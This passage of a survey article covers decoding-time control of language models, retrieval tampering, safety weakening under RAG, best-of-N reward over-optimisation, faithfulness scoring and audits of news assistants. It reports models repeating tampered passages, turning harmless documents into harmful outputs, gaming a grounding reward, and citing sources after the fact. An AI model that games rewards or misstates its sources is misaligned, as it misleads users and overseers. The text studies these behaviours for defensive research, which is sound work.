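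Tao and Agrawal address this by choosing between the two distributions at each token. If the distributions are similar and one token is clearly the most likely under the closed-book distribution, the system uses that distribution. Otherwise it uses the distribution computed with the passage, or a contrastive method if no token is clearly the most likely there. The system used the contrastive method for only 1% to 2% of tokens, and leaving it out made almost no difference, so most of the benefit came from choosing between the two distributions.

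Adding this choice to context-aware decoding raised average accuracy by 26 to 42 points in three open models, on questions selected to show when a passage should and shouldn't change the answer. The gain over ordinary RAG can be much smaller. On 100 questions with misleading passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50% without the passage, 29% with it, and 31% with Tao and Agrawal's method. This is probably because a persuasive passage makes the two distributions differ, and the system then favors the passage.

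Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) avoid exaggeration in *Grounded Decoding* by comparing ordinary RAG with a run that sees the documents but not the question. They take a weighted geometric average of the two distributions:

$$q(y)\propto p_{\mathrm{full}}(y)^{1-\eta}\,p_{\mathrm{docs}}(y)^{\eta},\qquad 0\le\eta<1.$$

The odds between any two tokens always lie between the odds in the two runs, whereas context-aware decoding can produce odds outside the range of its two runs. The weight $\eta$ rises when the runs disagree and falls when the search engine's relevance scores are low. A relevant document can still be false, and Shihab and colleagues say their trust score isn't meant to check facts.

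### A dial between memory and passage

CK-PLUG, which Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Parameters vs. Context*, can push the model either towards the passage or away from it. At each token it first checks for a conflict by comparing the entropy $H$ of the two distributions, a measure of the model's uncertainty. The difference is the confidence gain:

$$CG=H(p_0)-H(p_d).$$

A negative gain means that the passage made the model less certain, which CK-PLUG treats as a sign of conflict. For those tokens only, it replaces the usual log probabilities with

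$$s\log p_0(y)+(1-s)\log\frac{p_d(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

and applies a softmax. The dial $s$ runs from 0 (follow the passage) to 1 (follow the model's memory). The system also excludes tokens that rank low in both terms.

At $s=0.5$ the two $p_0$ terms cancel, leaving half of $\log p_d$. This ranks the tokens exactly as ordinary RAG does, so values of $s$ near 0.5 should change little. In the *red* and *blue* example, the passage raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, so the weighting by $s$ applies. *Blue* gets a probability of 0.86 at $s=0$, 0.45 at $s=0.5$ and 0.10 at $s=1$.

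Bi and colleagues tested the dial on Natural Questions, using passages edited to contain false answers. The table gives the memorisation ratio, which is higher when the model gives its own answer more often, and the share of questions on which the model still gave the passage's false answer at $s=1$. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Ratio, ordinary RAG | Ratio, $s=0$ | Ratio, $s=0.5$ | Ratio, $s=1$ | False answers, $s=1$ |
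|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2 | 12.3 | 41.4 | 71.5 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5 | 9.9 | 42.1 | 71.9 | 22.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.9 | 17.2 | 55.9 | 72.2 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3 | 9.0 | 27.1 | 63.2 | 30.2 |

For the two Llama models, the ratio rose by about the same amount in each half of the dial's range. Mistral's ratio rose mostly below 0.5, and Qwen's rose mostly above it. A user can therefore gradually adjust how much a frozen model relies on a source without rewording the prompt.

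The last column shows that the passage still affects the output when the dial is set fully to memory. One likely reason is that the conflict check misses passages that make the model confident in what they say. If a false passage raised the probability of *blue* from 0.1 to 0.99, entropy would fall to 0.08 bits. CK-PLUG would treat this as agreement and leave the probabilities unchanged at any dial setting.

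Reweighting every token would close this gap but damage the text. When Bi and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 at $s=0$, only 30.7% of outputs contained either the model's original answer or the passage's answer, compared to 74.8% with the conflict check and 78.9% with ordinary RAG.

CK-PLUG can also choose the weights automatically, giving more weight to whichever distribution has the lower entropy. With real search results, this raised Llama 3's accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, from 43.1% to 46.7%, but its accuracy at checking claims fell from 86.4% to 86.1%. Most of the changes across four models and six tasks were small gains. The automatic setting has the same weakness as the conflict check, because a false passage can make a model very certain.

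### Steering that doesn't depend on facts

Retrieval can also change how a model writes. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) used it to make models less toxic in *GOODTRIEVER*. They built two stores of the nearest-neighbour kind, one from toxic internet comments and one from harmless ones, and combined them with the model's own distribution:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p^{+}_{\mathrm{kNN}}(y\mid x)}{p^{-}_{\mathrm{kNN}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

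The plus sign marks the store of harmless comments, and the minus sign marks the store of toxic ones. A token gains probability if it follows similar text more often in harmless comments than in toxic ones.

The researchers sampled 25 continuations from GPT-2 large for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Goodtriever reduced the average toxicity score of each prompt's most toxic continuation from 0.39 to 0.22, and the chance that at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 from 25% to 4%. It also made the text slightly less fluent. It was about as effective as DExperts, the best earlier method, and took 43% less time to run. Its operators can add or remove examples without retraining anything, which is useful because offensive language changes over time.

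In *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) run the model over verified answers to a few questions and save its full set of next-token logits at each position, indexed by the preceding eight tokens. When the model later writes something similar, they average the matching logits and add a fraction of the average to the model's own.

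On 417 TruthfulQA questions, the share of answers that a judge model classified as true rose from 49.6% to 52.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, from 58.8% to 60.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 60.7% to 62.8% for Mistral 7B and from 64.3% to 70.0% for Gemma 2 9B. The first three gains are only seven to ten questions each, so they could partly be due to chance.

The saved logits may help by favouring the wording of careful answers. Supplying facts is probably not their main effect, because ten verified answers were enough for most of the benefit, and ten answers can't contain the facts for hundreds of unrelated questions. With a store built from WikiQA, a different set of questions, Gemma still scored 68.5% on TruthfulQA, although Qwen2.5-7B's gain disappeared. The logits mostly take effect when the model is unsure. In Qwen2.5-7B, they changed 37% of tokens in the most uncertain quarter of steps and almost none in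 the more certain half.

#### Two methods called GRAD

The two methods named GRAD have little in common beyond adjusting token probabilities. *GRAD: Graph-Retrieved Adaptive Decoding* (Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) stores a graph of which tokens follow which in a small set of questions and answers, with each link weighted by the model's logits. During generation, the system looks up the last token in the graph and raises the logits of the tokens that followed it.

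Llama 3.2 3B gained most on PreciseWikiQA, a set of factual questions, where its correct answers rose from 20.5% to 27.4%. The two small Qwen models gained one point or less. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, got better at recognising when a passage didn't contain the answer, rising from 39.8% to 49.5%. It also refused more of the factual questions, up from 15.5% to 25.7%. A graph that uses only the last token can't hold much information about a particular question, so some of these gains may come from copying the form of the example answers, including refusals.

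Lee, Hwang and colleagues presented *GRAD: Generalizing RAG Adaptation with Decoding* at the ACL conference in 2026. GRAD adapts RAG systems to new tasks by keeping the main model fixed and adding separate adjustments to its token probabilities. One adjustment brings in the benefit of a larger model, another adapts to a new subject area, and a third corrects for the influence of a document's position in the prompt. The system selects which adjustments to use for each task. Lee and colleagues report better accuracy on public benchmarks and on private data for which they had no labelled examples.

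### Access and computing costs

All these methods need the model's probabilities or logits at every step, and many hosted models don't provide them. Tao and Agrawal could test GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 with and without passages, but could not run their own method or context-aware decoding on either. Ordinary RAG and best-of-N need only text from the model, so they work with any hosted system. If a hosted model doesn't provide probabilities or logits, users have to use the prompt to control how much it relies on a source.

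Context-aware decoding, CK-PLUG, Grounded Decoding and Tao and Agrawal's method also run the model twice for each token. The extra run takes up to about as much computation as drawing a second answer. The nearest-neighbour methods need only one run, but they must store and search their examples. Saving full logits takes far more space than saving single tokens. The truthfulness method used 3 to 24 gigabytes for 100 examples, depending on the dataset.

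To avoid the slow step of reading many documents in one long prompt, Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, process each document separately. They merge the resulting predictions with an extension of context-aware decoding and report that the model can still combine information from different documents.

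## Tests of control: tampered text, unsafe answers and faulty scorers

People can change what a frozen model tells its users by writing or ranking the passages in a RAG system, or by building the scorer in a system that selects among samples. The change may be deliberate, as when an attacker edits a document, or accidental, as when a reward model scores a certain kind of answer too highly. Researchers study both by varying the documents or the scorer and measuring how the answers change.

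### Tampering with retrieved text

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker rewrites passages after the search has found them and before the model reads them. The attacker can't change the model, the index or the choice of passages. Someone who broke into a cache between the search engine and the model would have this access. The test used a small system in which Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to four bits per weight, read three passages for each of 37 questions. The passages came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and from ten texts that Fasolino wrote. In the prompt, Fasolino told the model to answer only from the passages or reply that it didn't have enough information.

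A program made the false edits by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation. It often found nothing to change. When asked to alter a number in all three passages, it succeeded only 6% of the time. Fasolino therefore sorted the 1,323 test answers by how many passages the program had actually edited. The fooled rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly with clean passages but not after tampering. All figures in the table are percentages.

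| Passages edited | Fooled | 95% interval | Repeated a false detail | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0–1.3 | 0 | 31.3 |
| 1 | 35.7 | 25.0–47.6 | 10.8 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 40.1–66.5 | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 51.5–92.0 | 15.2 | 62.9 |

The rows don't cover the same mix of questions, because some passages gave the program nothing to edit. The model declined 31.3% of the time in the top row but only 12.2% in a separate run with clean passages, so the top row probably contains more questions for which the search had failed. The harm clearly grows with the number of edited passages, but the different mix of questions makes the exact rate uncertain.

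The edits eliminated correct answers more often than they produced false ones. The 23.5% figure overstates the attacker's success, because more than half of the answers that repeated a false detail also declined to commit to it. In Jeripity Venkata's study, by contrast, models adopted a lone false sentence 85% to 99% of the time. The results may differ because Fasolino's prompt allowed the model to decline to answer, and the crude edits sometimes left contradictions in the text. An attacker who used a language model to write consistent passages would probably produce more false answers.

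Fasolino's controls show how much the model depended on its passages. It answered 77.6% of questions correctly with clean passages and 83.7% with none. The six-point gap is not a strict comparison, because the usual instruction to answer only from the passages had to be changed for the run without them. The model may have done worse with passages because it declined to answer when they weren't useful. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but declined to answer when the search returned nothing useful. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined in all 147 runs.

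A refusal is therefore a poor sign of tampering, because useless search results cause refusals too. The questions also concerned famous subjects that the model already knew, where retrieval helps least. After finding that a programming error had put a corrupted passage into the supposedly clean baseline of an earlier version, Fasolino reran the whole experiment and withdrew that version's ranking of the three kinds of edit.

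### Unsafe answers from harmless documents

Retrieval can also weaken the effect of a model's safety training when nobody has tampered with the text. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. The questions ranged from requests for malware to requests for tailored financial advice, so an unsafe answer was not always a dangerous one. The classifier Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. The researchers counted a document as unsafe only if two models both judged it unsafe, and by that test 94.7% of the searches returned only safe documents. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

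| Model | No retrieval | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
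| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |

With safe documents, the rate rose clearly in eight of the 11 models. Zephyr was already unsafe without retrieval, and Claude stayed below 1%. Gemma's low rate is misleading because the model also refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents. The last column combines the effect of unsafe documents with the effect of topic, because the searches that returned those documents mostly concerned malware, and models may answer malware questions differently anyway.

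In a sample of unsafe answers that followed safe documents, An and colleagues found that the model sometimes used the information for a new purpose. Given a text on how to counter climate change denial, one model used it to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses bare questions, carries over poorly to summarising sources. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more documents usually made it worse.

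A newer test only partly supports this result. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves instead of using a search. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a Wikipedia article containing the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless articles. Three classifiers judged each reply by majority vote.

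All five models were least safe when a document contained the answer. The share of replies that included the requested information rose from 6–26%, depending on the model, to 41–91%. With articles on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as they were closed-book, or safer, while Phi-4 was slightly less safe and Qwen 2.5 was clearly less safe. Every model was safest with random articles, partly because the models said that the documents lacked the information. Fasolino saw the same behaviour, and it doesn't show that the models were unwilling to help.

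The two studies' results may differ because they define a harmless document differently. Indira Saravanan and Fraser kept a question only if another model confirmed that the related articles didn't answer it. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two judges agreed, which may have let some partial answers through. The studies also tested different models. Limited computing resources kept the newer study to models of at most 14 billion parameters, and it left out commercial models because its questions would have broken their terms of service. Both groups conclude that a model's safety without retrieval is not enough to predict its safety with retrieval.

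### Measured over-optimisation

In selection, the corresponding fault is in the scorer rather than the text. Huang and colleagues tested their theory by drawing about 20,000 answers to each question from several small models and using four reward models to choose among random subsets. On GSM8K, accuracy under the weakest reward model, OASST, rose at first and then fell as N grew, while the chosen answers' scores kept rising. The table compares best-of-8,192 with inference-time pessimism, their alternative to best-of-N. It shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample, for OASST and for a much larger reward model, ArmoRM.

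| Model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3 Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral 7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With OASST as the scorer, best-of-N with more than 8,000 samples left every model less accurate than a single sample. Pessimism avoided this loss but improved little on a single sample. With ArmoRM, plain best-of-N did as well as pessimism or better, so pessimism can reduce accuracy when the scorer is good. The comparison slightly favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned its setting $\beta$ for each case but held N at 8,192. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N performed about as well as pessimism, which their theory predicts for questions that have a single right answer.

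Pessimism first uses the N samples to estimate the cut-off $\lambda$ in its weights, $\max(0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta)$. It then goes through the samples in order, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Samples after the accepted one have little effect, so accuracy levels off instead of falling.

For scores between 0 and $R$, the weights can't exceed $1+R/\beta$, however many samples the system draws. Suppose the model produces answer D with probability one in a million, and a faulty scorer gives D a score of 1 and every other answer 0. With $\beta=0.1$, pessimism can raise D's probability to at most about 11 in a million. Best-of-N would return D 0.8% of the time with N = 8,192 and 63% with N = 1,000,000.

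*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as N grew, and proposes another pessimistic method, whose accuracy kept improving with N. Yano and colleagues stop sampling early, which saved computation and reduced the losses on datasets where accuracy would have fallen, but couldn't raise accuracy where more samples always helped. Sriraman and Block warn that their capped version of best-of-N, which removes over-optimisation in theory, may be too conservative in practice.

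Selection with a faulty scorer can still do more good than harm. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies selection to robot actions. Over 60 cases with deliberately flawed scorers, going from one candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. A perfect scorer would have cut violations to 4.5%, so the flaws removed most of the safety gain. In one group of tasks, picked because it showed the problem clearly, violations rose from 10% to 18% as the number of candidates went from 30 to 75.

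Adding a safety filter before the scorer doesn't fully solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows that if the filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers, choosing the highest-scoring accepted answer can amplify those errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is unsafe but passes the filter, and the scorer gives such answers the highest scores. Best-of-64 would return one of them 6.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a single sample.

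### Choosing N when the score keeps rising

The score of the chosen answer rises with N whether or not accuracy does, so it can't show when to stop raising N. Checking the accuracy of best-of-N would take many labelled answers for every N. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, estimate that accuracy from only one labelled answer per question and a pool of unlabelled ones. They use the factor by which best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability, which depends only on how the answer's score ranks among the model's samples.

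When every exact wording is rare, this factor is close to $N\,F(y)^{N-1}$, where $F(y)$ is again the probability that a single sample scores no higher than $y$. At N = 64, an answer that outscores 99% of the samples becomes 34 times as likely, and one that outscores only half of them is almost never selected. Weighting each labelled answer by this factor gives an estimate of how accurate best-of-N would be. The researchers reduce the noise in this estimate by also predicting each answer's correctness from its score.

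They offer two rules for choosing N. The first picks the N with the highest estimated accuracy. The second, more cautious rule computes a lower confidence bound on each N's gain over a single sample and picks the N with the highest bound, or keeps N = 1 if no bound is positive. As the number of labelled answers grows, the cautious rule has at least a 95% chance of not reducing accuracy below that of a single sample. The table gives the average accuracy gain on GSM8K, in percentage points, for two reward models, OASST and the better Skywork.

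| Model | OASST, N = 256 | OASST, cautious rule | Skywork, N = 256 | Skywork, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.23 | +3.98 | +23.71 | +20.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.51 | −0.05 | +15.92 | +14.12 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.50 | −0.19 | +3.11 | +2.23 |

The same reward model helped Gemma and hurt Qwen, so an operator has to test each pairing of model and scorer. For Qwen with OASST, not selecting at all worked best. The rule that uses the estimates as they are chose a harmful N in 73% of 100 repetitions. The cautious rule did so in 14%, still well above 5%, because large values of N put nearly all the weight on a few answers. At N = 256, the 3,973 labelled answers gave an effective sample size of only about 25, so the check is least precise where over-optimisation is most likely.

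### Weighing the scorer against the model

An operator can also decide how much to trust the scorer. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, aim for the distribution

$$q(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ weights the model's own probabilities and $\beta$ weights the score, now by multiplying it instead of dividing it. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary tilting. Suppose a model gives the right answer probability 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, and the scorer rates the wrong one a point higher. Tilting with $\beta=1$ lowers the right answer's probability to 0.36, and raising $\alpha$ to 3 brings it back to 0.55.

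Wang and colleagues chose the two weights by maximising accuracy on 200 questions with known answers. In one test they paired LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with an artificial scorer whose error rate they could set. LLaVA alone scored 66.1%. As the scorer got worse, so did a system that followed only the scorer, while the calibrated system's accuracy fell to about LLaVA's own. Once the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the best $\beta$ became negative. The system then gained accuracy by treating a high score as a sign of a wrong answer.

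On GSM8K, four small language models scored each candidate answer by the probability they assigned to its text. Choosing among Gemma 3 1B's answers with calibrated weights on these scores gave 62.8% accuracy, against 59.4% for the best version of best-of-N and 43.7% for a single sample. Much of this gain probably came from using a better model's scores, since Phi-3.5 Mini, the strongest of the four, had by far the largest weight. When Phi-3.5 Mini wrote the answers, calibration did no better than best-of-N. The experiments cover only questions with checkable answers, and calibrating without trustworthy labels would tune the system towards the wrong goal.

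### What each method limits and what an operator can inspect

Best-of-N cannot make any answer more than N times as likely as it is under the model alone, even if an attacker builds the scorer. This limit gives little protection against bad answers that the model already produces fairly often. If 5% of its answers to a question are unsafe, a hostile scorer choosing among 64 samples can return an unsafe one 96% of the time.

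RAG has no comparable limit, since one false passage can make D the usual answer. But an operator can read the passage, compare it with the original and remove it. To catch tampering of the kind Fasolino studied, the operator must record the text the model received, because the index would still hold the clean version. In many of the unsafe answers An and colleagues found, the documents looked harmless, so reading them wouldn't have prevented those answers.

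A reward model's faults are harder to find than a false passage, because they lie in its weights and show up only in the answers it scores highest. They can also affect every question, while a false passage affects only the questions it is retrieved for. An operator can log all the candidates with their scores and have people check some of them, but a small sample may miss rare faults.

When a system uses both methods, the writer of the passage usually has more control over the answer than the builder of the scorer. Suppose a false passage gives D a probability of 0.95 and leaves the right answer, A, at 0.01. Even a perfect scorer choosing among 64 samples would recover A only 47% of the time. If a true passage gives A 0.95 and leaves the popular wrong answer, B, at 0.02, a hostile scorer can return B 73% of the time from the same number of samples, but it can't make D likely.

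## Audits of faithfulness scores, citations and deployed systems

Checking every answer by hand is expensive, so operators of RAG systems often have a language model grade answers for faithfulness. The same grades could be used to choose among samples in best-of-N, and any flaw in the grading would then affect which answers users see.

### How an automatic faithfulness score works

A judge model splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against the passages. Two widely used tools turn these checks into a score in different ways. RAGAS counts the claims that the passages support, while DeepEval counts the claims that they don't contradict:

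$$F_{\text{support}}=\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}},\qquad F_{\text{no conflict}}=\frac{\text{claims not contradicted}}{\text{all claims}}.$$

Suppose an answer makes four claims, and the passages support two, contradict one and don't mention the fourth. The first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.75. With no passages at all, the same answer scores 0 by the first formula and 1 by the second.

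*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) used DeepEval to score GPT-4o-mini's answers to 250 biomedical questions. The model answered with ten passages from each of five search methods in turn, and again with no passages. The average faithfulness score was 0.89 to 0.90 with passages and 0.978 without. The score was higher without passages only because an answer can't contradict passages that don't exist, so the difference doesn't show that retrieval made the answers less faithful. A separate score for how directly the answers addressed the questions was 0.66 to 0.70 with passages and 0.29 without.

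The faithfulness score also barely changed with the quality of the search. The share of retrieved text that was relevant ranged from 67% to 85% across the five methods, while faithfulness varied by less than 0.01. Bal and Puhan credit their prompt, in which they told the model to use only the documents and to reply that the evidence was insufficient if they didn't contain the answer. Such a reply contradicts nothing, so refusals may account for some of the high scores. GPT-4o-mini also graded its own answers.

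### Faithfulness and the quality of the search

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, measured faithfulness with RAGAS, so DeepEval's definition can't explain their results. They varied eight parts of a RAG system, including the encoder, the chunking and the reranker, and ran 167 of the 30,720 possible combinations. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, which is higher when the right documents rank near the top of the first ten results. The correlation between NDCG@10 and faithfulness was −0.01. About 5% of the systems combined high faithfulness with poor retrieval, and 6% combined low faithfulness with good retrieval.

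Random error may hide some of the relationship between search quality and faithfulness, since the test of generated answers used only 56 questions per system. But the two measures were also associated with different components. The choice of encoder mattered most for search quality and hardly at all for faithfulness, which depended most on how the system rewrote the question before searching and whether it checked the evidence before answering.

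A system can therefore get a high faithfulness score while retrieving the wrong documents. When Levy and colleagues enlarged the collection from about 5,000 documents to 200,000, their standard pipeline found the right documents less often, but its faithfulness score did not decline. They suggest this is because a larger collection contains more documents that also support the right answer. The score would also not decline if the model were accurately repeating wrong documents.

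The score also depends on the judge. Levy and colleagues used GPT-5.1 both to write and to grade the answers, then had Claude Opus 4.7 regrade 220 examples. The two sets of grades correlated at only 0.44. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the scores changed but the ranking of the main systems did not. Faithfulness scores averaged over many answers may therefore be good enough to compare systems. Disagreement between judges is a bigger problem for best-of-N, which ranks individual answers to the same question.

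### Choosing answers by their faithfulness score

A system that selects answers by DeepEval's formula would favour vague ones. Suppose 5% of a model's samples are too vague to contradict anything, and each of the others contains one claim that the judge rejects. Best-of-16 would return a vague answer 56% of the time. RAGAS's formula gives no credit for unsupported claims, but it can still favour short answers. If the judge accepts each claim in a good answer with probability 0.95, a one-claim answer gets a perfect score 95% of the time and a ten-claim answer 60% of the time.

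If each sample has its own search and the system grades each answer against the passages used to write it, DeepEval's formula would favour samples whose search found nothing relevant, because irrelevant passages are the hardest to contradict. RAGAS's formula would avoid this problem but still wouldn't show whether a passage is true.

In the earlier example of four samples with separate searches, a perfect scorer returned the correct answer, A, 99.7% of the time. Suppose again that 20% of searches fail and return the false passage naming D, and that the model follows it with probability 0.95. RAGAS's formula gives a perfect score to A when the true passage supports it and to D when the false passage does. If the system picks at random among the top-scoring answers, it returns A only 80% of the time and D the other 20%, because the scoring filters out answers that ignored their passage but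 not answers that followed a false one.

This is the kind of over-optimisation that reward models produce. Bal and Puhan recommend reading faithfulness alongside relevance to the question. A scorer that used both would at least penalise vague answers, but to catch D it would need evidence from outside the passage that named D.

### Citations that support a claim and citations that explain it

A citation shows readers where to check a claim, and many will assume that the model got the claim from there. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. In the paper's example, a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that happens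 to agree. The paper calls this post-rationalisation. Readers can't detect it by checking the document, because the document does support the claim.

Some systems write the answer first, then look for documents to cite in a separate step. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. It writes its citations along with the answer, which should give it a better chance of citing what it used. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five passages for each question.

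The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the question again. The bare phrase is not evidence for anything, so the model should not have cited the altered document for it. The model cited that document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when the model had originally judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had originally cited it for something else.

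Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The 57% is how often the model cited a document altered to attract a citation, and the rate for ordinary citations could be much lower. Adding "Emperor penguin" to the end of a relevant document about large penguins also makes it look more like real support. The experiment does show that matching words strongly affect which documents Command R+ cites, but not whether the answers came from memory. It covers only that model, which is now old.

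Removing the cited document and asking again is a more direct test. On the invented question, the probability of A would drop from 0.95 to 0.02, showing that the model needed the passage. The probability of "Berlin" would hardly change. An unchanged probability could also mean that another passage contained the same fact, so the test also needs a closed-book run. An operator can estimate these probabilities by repeated sampling, without access to the model's logits. GopherCite's human ratings included no such test.

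### Rewarding a model for using what it read

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to make better use of its search results. The model alternates between reasoning, searching and reading before it answers. An existing version, Search-R1, had learned this through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Zhou and colleagues also rewarded reasoning grounded in the documents just retrieved, as judged by a 14-billion-parameter model trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels.

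The table gives averages over seven question-answering benchmarks, as percentages. The format reward is an extra reward for laying out the output correctly.

| Reward during training | Correct answers | Reasoning grounded in documents | Answer supported by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Correct answers and format | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| Correct answers and grounding, phased in | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
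| Correct answers and grounding, from the start | 43.3 | 76.6 | not reported |

The first two versions were almost equally accurate, but they differed greatly in how well their reasoning matched the documents. The version with the format reward often went straight to its next search without discussing what it had found. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a reader can trace an answer to its sources.

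Phasing in the grounding reward after the first pass through the training data improved both accuracy and grounding. Applying it from the start gave the best grounding score but almost no gain in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues describe this as the model learning to game the reward. A best-of-N system that used the same judge as its scorer would face the same risk.

The gains in grounding are less certain than the gain in accuracy, because the judge that supplied the reward also graded the results. That judge agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from before the model was trained against the judge. The 1.6-point gain in accuracy doesn't depend on the judge, and three further training runs gave similar accuracy. None of these measures is a causal test, so a model that answered from memory and then wrote reasoning to fit the documents could score well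 on all of them.

### Audits of news answers

An auditor of a deployed assistant usually sees only the answer and its links. For the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of four assistants. They had asked the assistants 30 questions about the news, in 14 languages, in May and June 2025. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The grading criteria included factual accuracy and whether the cited sources supported the claims.

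Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, which the EBU and BBC define as something that could materially mislead the user. The table gives the rate for each assistant.

| Assistant | Any significant issue, % | Significant sourcing issue, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |

Across all four, 31% of the answers had significant sourcing issues and 20% had significant accuracy issues. At least 11% therefore had significant sourcing issues but no significant accuracy issues. Sourcing issues included missing sources and sources that didn't support the claim. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer.

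For the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, 47% of answers had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. When a story changes fast, an answer can be faithful to its source and still be wrong, because the source may give yesterday's death toll.

The BBC had done a smaller study earlier, and the share of its own answers with significant issues fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the later one. All these figures call for some caution because the graders worked for the organisations whose material the assistants were using, and asking for a particular broadcaster's sources may have made sourcing harder. The products have also changed a lot since mid-2025. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

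In a 2026 audit, NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots. *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. A faithfulness score would not detect this problem, because the answers may have summarised their sources accurately and the score does not take into account who runs a source.

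The other result is more encouraging. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Assistants evidently don't follow every false page they find, although laboratory models usually accept a single false sentence in the prompt. Real searches often return corrections along with the falsehood, and the products may filter their sources.

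### Error rates with search on and off

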